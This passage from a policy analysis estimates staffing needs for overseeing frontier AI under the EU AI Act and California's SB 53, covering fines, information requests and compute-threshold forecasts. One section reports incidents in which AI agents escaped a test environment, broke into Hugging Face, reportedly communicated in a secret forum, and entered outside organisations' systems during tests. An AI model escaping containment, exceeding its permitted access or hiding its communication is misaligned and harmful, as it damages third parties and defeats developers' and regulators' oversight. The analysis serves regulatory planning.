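Each of these steps is likely to take more staff time than the one before. A request may take a lawyer and an engineer a few weeks, while an evaluation needs several people who know how to test frontier models. An order to withdraw a product would probably lead to a court case.

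The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The same maximum very likely applies to ignoring a request or refusing access to a model, as Mondaq writes. Lawfare puts the cap for those violations at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Mondaq traces that lower cap to another article of the Act, which covers misleading information about AI systems given to national authorities and certification bodies.

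### An estimate of the work per provider

The table gives a rough guess at the work created if each EU provider releases two new models a year. The figures are assumptions, chosen to show which tasks matter most.

| Task for one provider | Assumed staff-years |
|---|---|
| Review the safety framework | 0.25 |
| Review two model reports | 0.5 |
| Prepare questions and check the replies | 0.5 |
| Follow up incident reports | 0.25 |
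| Test both models, with five people spending three months on each | 2.5 |
| Total | 4 |

Without testing, overseeing each provider takes 1.5 staff-years, so five providers need 7.5 staff-years and 15 need 22.5. With testing, each provider takes 4 staff-years, so five need 20 and 15 need 60.

If leave, training and management take up a quarter of officials' time, the safety unit's 38 people supply about 28 staff-years and the two units together supply 54. The safety unit could do all the paperwork for 15 providers, or the paperwork and the testing for five. Even the two units together would have too few staff to do the paperwork and full testing for 15 providers, and the compliance unit has many other things to do.

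Whether there are enough staff depends mostly on how thoroughly the office tests each model. If two people spent only a month on each model, X would fall to about 1.8, and the safety unit could just about cover 15 providers. A month might be enough to repeat some of a developer's own tests, but it would be very little time to look for dangerous abilities the developer had missed.

### What California's law requires of officials

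SB 53 creates a small but steady flow of documents. The deadlines below come from the law's text, as published by the California Legislature.

| What the developer provides | Who must provide it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Large frontier developers | Review every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Published report on a new or substantially modified frontier model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | No later than the model's release |
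| Confidential summary of risks from internal use of models | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it |
| Warning of an imminent risk of death or serious injury from such an incident | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours, to a suitable authority |

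On a quarterly schedule, five large developers would send Cal OES 20 risk summaries a year and eight would send 32. If one person spent two weeks on each, the summaries would take 40 to 64 weeks of work. Two people who each work about 45 weeks a year could do about 90 weeks of work, so they would have some time left for incident reports and the annual report to the legislature.

Whistleblower complaints to the Attorney General are harder to predict. SB 53's own protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so there may be few complaints. Each could still take a long time to investigate, because it might concern a training run or a test that nobody outside the company knows about.

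The eight Justice posts also have to cover enforcement. A large developer can face a civil penalty if it:

- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a false or misleading statement that the law forbids
- fails to report an incident
- breaks its own safety framework

Officials can easily notice a missing document, but checking whether a company has followed its own framework is much harder, because SB 53 gives the state no right to inspect the company. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the redacted information for five years, but the statute doesn't entitle officials to see it on request.

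If an SB 53 case needs about the same resources as the department expected an online gambling case to need, the SB 53 budget would pay for two to four cases at a time. That is a lot for a law that covers five to eight large developers. California's officials are more likely to lack evidence for a case than the staff to take it to court.

### The first information requests

The AI Office first used its new powers about three weeks after getting them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first information requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that companies had already received them (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Virkkunen confirmed the requests to Euractiv that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques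 de sécurité*).

The office sent two sets of requests. For one set, developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain how they secure their models, use independent evaluators and monitor models after release. The other set, about copyright and transparency, went to more than 30 companies. If the 34 people in the compliance unit handled all the replies to that second set, there was roughly one official per company.

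The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them more demanding than that. The office expected providers to have already worked out whether they had a model with systemic risk, prepared their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or complied in another way.

These powers seem to have saved the office some of the work of chasing companies for answers, leaving more time to read them. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that larger providers were reluctant to share information while the office couldn't yet compel them to. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that all the leading companies had answered the August security questions by early November (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*).

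The office was still analysing the companies' replies on 9 November, 11 weeks after the first requests, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The delay doesn't prove that the office is short of staff, since the companies needed some of those weeks to write their answers.

The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) also explains that a request for information is only a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. Some press reports in October said the Commission was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but in November Virkkunen still described opening investigations as a possible next step.

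### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, shortly before the Commission's powers took effect, AI agents built on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests.

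The breach is a useful test of the argument from small numbers, which relies on the average workload over the year. Serious incidents come without warning, and the same weakness may affect several companies at once. Virkkunen mentioned losses of control at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at independent organisations that evaluate models, when she addressed the Scientific Panel on 9 October, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Those four companies are among the five most likely to be covered by the EU's strictest rules.

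On the assumptions above, the safety unit could supervise and test five providers with 20 of its 28 staff-years. If each serious incident occupied five officials for six months, or 2.5 staff-years, one incident at each of four companies would add 10 staff-years. The total would then be 30, and the unit would have to postpone some of its tests when officials had most reason to want the results.

According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about the first incidents before the news became public. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies also handed over documents voluntarily, that the AI Office found these insufficient, and that both had since received formal requests. Those requests may have been part of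 the August round.

On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had happened, which had taken place in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen admitted the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. She also said the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

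Her last remark is a problem for any estimate of X that relies on incident reports, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. To find such incidents, officials would have to examine the developer's monitoring, compare its account with those of the victims, or test the models themselves, all of which take longer than reading a report.

The incidents also raised a legal question for the office. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to models in testing. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico replied that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If a company challenges that view in court, the compliance unit's lawyers will have to defend it, and the outcome could determine how many future incidents the office can pursue.

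In California, the same breach may have created no work for Cal OES. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

The closest match is a third category, for a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls and so materially increases catastrophic risk. Diário de Notícias reported that the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a secret forum, which might qualify as deception. But the law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, so OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report. The public can't find out what OpenAI decided, because incident reports are exempt from California's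 public records law.

### Outside estimates of the staff needed

Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, more than twice the present 72. If all 38 posts proposed for 2027 went to the two supervising units, they would still be 50 people short of 160.

Lawfare cites the recommendation but doesn't describe how Pour Demain reached it. With 15 providers, 160 people would be almost 11 per provider, far above the 4 staff-years in the illustration. Pour Demain may have expected more providers by 2030, assumed much deeper testing or included the supervision of ordinary general-purpose models. The number is the considered opinion of a think tank that follows the office closely, but without knowing the method, we can't use it to determine how much work each provider creates.

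Politicians who worked on the Act have also called for more staff. Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, argued that within a year the office should have more than 200 people implementing the AI rules. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said in autumn 2026 that staffing was still far too low for the risks, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Voss and Benifei wanted strong enforcement, so they may overstate the need, but no outside estimate suggests the office has too many people.

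The UK's AI Security Institute is a better guide to what technical testing requires, because testing is a large part of its work. If it assigned all of its roughly 90 technical staff (as of August 2025) to five developers, it would have about 18 for each, compared with 7.6 staff of all kinds per developer in the EU's safety unit. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the British government had set it up to work like a start-up, without much of the usual bureaucracy, so each employee may also get more done.

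The comparison isn't exact, because the institute also does research. The EU's safety unit could also rely on some of the institute's findings instead of repeating its tests. Still, the British government decided it needed about 90 technical staff before it had any developers to supervise by law, which suggests that 38 people are too few to both test frontier models thoroughly and enforce a law.

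### Ways to manage with a small staff

Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, told Soares that with so few enforcement staff, the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. She said it could start with areas such as cyber risks, as long as it didn't neglect biological risks and loss of control just because no visible accident had happened yet.

Concentrating on three developers is probably the best use of the present staff. If the safety unit worked only on them, it would have more than 12 people for each. But the office can't choose its work freely. The Commission has promised more information requests to companies that haven't signed the Code, whether or not their models are the most capable, and the copyright requests alone went to more than 30 companies. Focusing on three developers would also leave the others with little scrutiny, and a company slightly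 behind the frontier may have weaker safeguards.

Disclosure laws like SB 53 may need fewer officials, because once a company publishes its framework and its reports on new models, researchers, journalists and competitors can point out problems at no cost to the state. That is a good reason not to judge California by its headcount alone. But the quarterly summaries of internal risks are confidential, so outsiders can't check them. If a developer's most dangerous model is one it hasn't released, the two people at Cal OES may be the only people outside the company who learn of the risk.

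Large fines might also make companies comply without regular inspections. A fine deters a company when the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught is greater than what the company saves by breaking the rule. Lawfare calculates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. If Alphabet could save €5 million by skipping a safety evaluation, a 0.1% chance of the maximum fine would outweigh the saving, because the expected fine would be more than €9 million.

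In California, a $1 million penalty wouldn't outweigh a saving of $5 million, even if the company were certain to pay it. The Attorney General would need to prove at least six violations for the penalties to exceed the saving, though the company might worry more about its reputation than about the money.

The EU's fines are a stronger deterrent on paper, but companies know that the Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum. Lawfare notes that the Commission's early cases under the Digital Services Act produced no fines in their first year, although it had a larger staff for them. Fining American companies is also politically difficult. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law in 2026, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned of "a very big price". Fines can't fully replace staff, because the chance of catching a violation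 depends partly on how many officials are looking for one.

Outside evaluators could take over testing, the most labour-intensive part of the job, which accounts for 2.5 of the 4 staff-years per provider in the illustration. Virkkunen told ECO that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test them, and the August requests included questions about this. If every provider paid for thorough independent tests and gave the office the full results, overseeing 15 providers would take officials only 22.5 staff-years, plus the time to check the evaluators' work.

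That checking could take a while, because officials would have to decide whether the evaluators were competent and independent of the developer, and whether they had tested the right things. They would also have to consider whether the tests were safe, since Virkkunen included independent evaluators among the organisations that had lost control of AI agents.

More staff wouldn't solve every problem with testing either. According to The New Indian Express, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export control orders, and an EU official conceded that this could happen again. During those months, neither the office's engineers nor any contractor it hired could have tested the model without Anthropic's cooperation and the US government's consent.

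## How the balance shifts as more models cross the thresholds

The number of models above both thresholds will probably grow faster than the number of companies developing them or the staff overseeing them. Epoch AI's central forecast in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is about 30 notable models above California's threshold of 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If neither law changes, officials will probably have less time for each model, even if they still have as much time for each company.

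### Why a fixed threshold covers more models each year

Developers have multiplied the compute in their largest training runs by about 4.6 a year. Most of the growth comes from money, since spending on the hardware for the largest run has roughly tripled every year. Each dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much computing speed as it did a year earlier, and Epoch expects training runs to get about 13% longer each year at first. Together these give

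3 × 1.3 × 1.13 ≈ 4.4

which is close to the overall trend.

Cheaper hardware would bring more developers over the thresholds even if their budgets stayed the same. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in 100 days takes about 2,900 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. Epoch puts the 2023 cost of an H100, including its share of servers and networking, at $24,000 to $48,000, so at the midpoint these chips would have cost about $105 million. If each dollar buys 1.3 times as much speed every year, equally powerful hardware would have cost about $48 million by mid-2026. Reaching California's threshold in the same time would take ten times as much hardware, or about $480 million at mid-2026 prices. Developers can rent the chips or use them for several models, so a single model costs less than the hardware.

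Budgets have grown. Josh You estimates in a November 2026 Epoch AI publication that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that spending pays for running models for customers, so training budgets may not have grown as fast.

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold rises so quickly because training compute is growing for nearly all models, including those well behind the leaders. Epoch AI expects the yearly number of notable models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to grow by only 11% a year, reaching 11 in 2030. But a training run of 10^26 operations, which was at the frontier in 2025, will be about average for a notable model by 2030.

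### How models gain capability without crossing the line

Better training methods let a developer get the same capability from less compute. The compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 every year, according to existing estimates that Epoch's researchers consider uncertain. At those rates, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP at the start of 2024 would take between 6.7 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP at the start of 2027. The lower figure is below 10^23 FLOP, where the Commission starts to treat models as general-purpose.

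The industry has tended to use these savings to train larger models rather than smaller ones, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The leading developers therefore stay above the threshold, but a company with a modest budget can stay below it and build a model as capable as those only the leaders could build a few years earlier.

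A model can also become more capable after training by using more compute on each question. OpenAI's o1, for example, works through a problem at length before answering. Recital 111 covers compute that improves a model before deployment, so the compute used to answer questions doesn't count towards the threshold. Erben and colleagues think such techniques have weakened the link between capability and pre-training compute.

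Jason Li of Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity as a whole. If developers move money from training models to running them, fewer models than forecast will cross the thresholds. Officials would then have fewer models to oversee but not necessarily less risk, because some of the most capable models could fall below the thresholds.

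### Forecasts of the number of models

Epoch AI's researchers begin their forecast by estimating the compute of the largest training run in each future year. They assume that other models will be distributed below it roughly as they have been since 2010, with an adjustment for how many developers stay close to the leader. They then predict how many notable models will appear each year, draw that many at random from the distribution, and count those above the threshold. They repeat the draw to show how much the result depends on chance and on the inputs.

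| Scenario | Largest hardware cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads to more models | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

Even the conservative scenario has six times as many models in 2030 as in 2027. The number rises in every scenario, but the estimates differ too much to base staffing plans on, because an office that hired for 61 models would be badly understaffed if there were 528.

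These figures are for California's threshold, but they also give a rough idea of what will happen at the EU's. The largest training runs grow 4.6 times a year, or tenfold in about a year and a half, so the number of models above 10^25 FLOP should be about the same as the number above 10^26 18 months later. This works fairly well for the one date we can check. The median forecast of 30 models above 10^26 at the start of 2027 corresponds to 30 above 10^25 in mid-2025, when Epoch AI had identified 33.

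The median forecast also has about 80 models above 10^26 by the start of 2028. Shifting the figures by 18 months, and allowing for fewer model releases in earlier years, gives around 60 to 80 models above the EU threshold by mid-2026 and 180 to 235 by mid-2028. This conversion is rough, but it fits Bertuzzi's April report of tens more models about to cross the threshold.

Epoch AI counts a new training run and everything built on it as one model, much as the Commission does. But its totals are a poor measure of the regulator's workload, because they omit less notable models and never drop old ones. An office needs few staff to oversee withdrawn models, so the number of new models each year is a better measure. That number also rises in the median forecast, from about 20 models above California's threshold in 2026 to about 50 in 2027.

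### Why companies should increase more slowly

A developer counts as one company, however many models it releases. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the models.

Going by release dates, the list had four models from three developers at the end of 2023. Eighteen months later, it had about eight times as many models and four times as many developers. The newcomers included China's Zhipu and Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco, but the established developers released new models faster.

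Judging by the list, Mistral is also more likely to be in the EU's count than its signature on the Code of Practice suggests. Epoch estimates, with low precision, that Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

The gap between the two counts could narrow. As the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP falls, more companies will be able to afford it, including some that modify other developers' models. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AI Office drafted its rule on modifications assuming that none yet came close to the systemic-risk cutoff. That assumption will become less safe as compute gets cheaper. No forecast of the number of companies seems to exist, and Epoch's researchers named one as a priority for future work.

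California's revenue test also limits the number of companies in the upper tier. A start-up may be able to afford 10^26 operations long before it earns $500 million a year, so cheaper compute is more likely to add companies to the lower tier than to the upper one.

### A projection of the EU's staff ratios

Suppose the EU fills all 38 posts proposed for 2027, while the number of models doubles and the number of providers rises by a third.

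| | Starting point | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in the two supervising units | 72 | 110 |
| Models above 10^25 FLOP | 30 | 60 |
| Staff per model | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Providers | 15 | 20 |
| Staff per provider | 4.8 | 5.5 |

The office would have more staff per company but fewer per model. With the 38 posts, staff per model would fall if there were more than 45 models, and staff per provider would fall if there were more than 22 providers.

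The projection assumes that every new post goes to the two supervising units, that everyone who leaves is replaced, and that the recruits work on models with systemic risk. The last assumption is optimistic, since the Commission wants the posts partly for new duties the Omnibus added. The starting point may also be out of date. If 60 models are above the threshold, the current ratio is 1.2, and the new posts would raise it to 1.8.

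Which ratio matters more depends on what the officials do. In the earlier illustration, overseeing a provider that releases two models a year takes four staff-years, including thorough tests of both. Twenty such providers would need 80 staff-years, and the two units' 110 people supply about 82 staff-years after leave, training and management. If each provider released three models a year, the same work would take 110 staff-years, and the units would be about a quarter short. The third model would add little work for an office that mainly read safety frameworks.

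If there were 200 models in 2028, as the rough conversion suggests, 110 people would be about one person for every two models. Keeping the ratio at 2.4 people per model would take 480 people, more than three times the current staff of the entire AI Office.

### The Commission's review of the threshold

Under Article 51 of the Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, taking account of developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms make a model of a given size more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold, while better hardware brings more models over it, which is a reason to raise it. Parliament and the Council can each block a delegated act, so the Commission can't change the threshold immediately.

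Most of those pressing for a change want a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for an increase to reduce the burden on their own companies. He also reported that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who favoured revising the threshold and letting companies rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief national governments on 18 September 2025, and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify the EU's digital rules.

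Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, reviewed twice a year. They thought that 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably don't pose systemic risks, and that the threshold works best when it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They thought the number should depend partly on the regulator's resources, the purpose of the rules and the cost to companies. They also asked how many models the enforcers could realistically evaluate thoroughly, a question to which the Commission has not published an answer.

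Their study does not represent the Commission's position, and the Commission's intentions are less clear. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and put work on the criteria for systemic risk lower down the list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, and in May it described the threshold as under review.

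The Omnibus amendments that entered into force in July left the existing duties for general-purpose models in place (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). Two meetings in November 2026 were natural occasions to discuss changing the threshold. Uuk (2026) mentions no item on it in his summary of the national governments' meeting on 18 November (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), and the European Commission mentions none in its account of the experts' meeting on 23 November (*AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). The review may be continuing privately.

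Companies' positions are harder to establish. In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, lobbyists accepted compute as an imperfect measure for now but wanted the option of a test based on capabilities. They conceded that benchmarks were not yet reliable enough to use alone, partly because models quickly reach top scores on them.

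### California's yearly recommendations

California's Department of Technology must consider comparable thresholds in federal law and international standards, along with the views of academics, industry and the open-source community, when it prepares its first recommendations, due by 1 January 2027. If the EU moved its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the department would have a good reason to keep California's, because the two would match.

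If the legislature accepts a recommendation made in January 2027 and passes an ordinary bill that year, the change would normally take effect at the start of 2028. Epoch's median forecast is that about 80 models will exceed the current threshold by then, compared with 30 a year earlier.

Little of the California staff's work depends on the number of models, so this delay matters less for them than it would for officials in Brussels. Fifty more models would mean fifty more published reports, which the staff could choose whether to read. The department may therefore have more reason to worry about capable models below the threshold, which California has no power to designate individually.

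### The case for raising the line and the case for keeping it

Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP would shorten the list of covered models considerably. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI had identified by mid-2025, 25 have a numerical estimate of training compute, and 23 of those would have dropped out. The two above 10^26 are xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. If Epoch's median forecast is right, 30 models will be above the new line at the start of 2027, and a staff of 110 officials would have 3.7 people per model. They could test those models properly instead of processing documents about old ones, and smaller European companies would avoid duties designed for frontier models. The Commission could still designate a dangerous model below the line.

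The largest training runs are growing tenfold in about 18 months, so raising the threshold tenfold would return the number of models above it to roughly what it was a year and a half earlier. The Commission would soon have to decide again whether to raise it.

Defenders of the present threshold can point to the models that a higher one would exclude. GPT-4.5, at an estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, was one of OpenAI's most advanced models in early 2025 and would have fallen outside the presumption. Models trained with a given amount of compute also become more capable each year. At the rates above, matching a 10^25 FLOP model from 2027 would have taken between 10 and nearly 800 times as much compute in 2023. Erben and colleagues point out that society may be better protected against such a model by then, but nobody can be sure of that in advance.

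Keeping a model covered is also worthwhile even if no official ever tests it, because its provider still owes the full set of safety duties. Raising the threshold saves officials' time but removes all of those duties for the models it drops, and the office could save much of that time by giving older models less attention instead. Designating dangerous models individually is only a partial substitute for coverage, because someone has to find them first, and searching among models whose providers no longer report to the office also takes staff.

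Raising the threshold is therefore easier to justify as a way to reduce the burden on companies than as a way to reduce officials' workload. Both arguments would be stronger if the Commission could show that the models a higher threshold would exempt are harmless, but it has hardly had the staff to carry out the necessary evaluations.

Several proposals try to avoid the choice. Erben and colleagues suggest a threshold that moves with the frontier, for example one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. In Epoch's median scenario, this would cover about 11 new notable models in 2030, a number the office could plan for. But companies would find it harder to predict whether the rules applied to them, and one developer's very large training run could raise the threshold enough to exempt its rivals, even though their models were no safer than before.

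The think tank ICFG would instead keep the existing class, add a higher one for severe systemic risk, and prioritise enforcement by compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an earlier paper with the same main title as the Commission's study, takes a similar approach. It uses compute as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, and leaves the choice of safety measures to the evaluations that follow. Under a two-level system, the developer of a model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP would still have to report incidents, but officials would spend most of their testing time on models a hundred times larger.

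All of these thresholds depend on companies reporting their compute honestly. The more duties a threshold adds, the more a company gains by reporting a figure just below it. Uuk reports that The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain have asked EU leaders for the capacity to verify what providers declare, in an open letter whose supporters include the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Those checks would also need staff.
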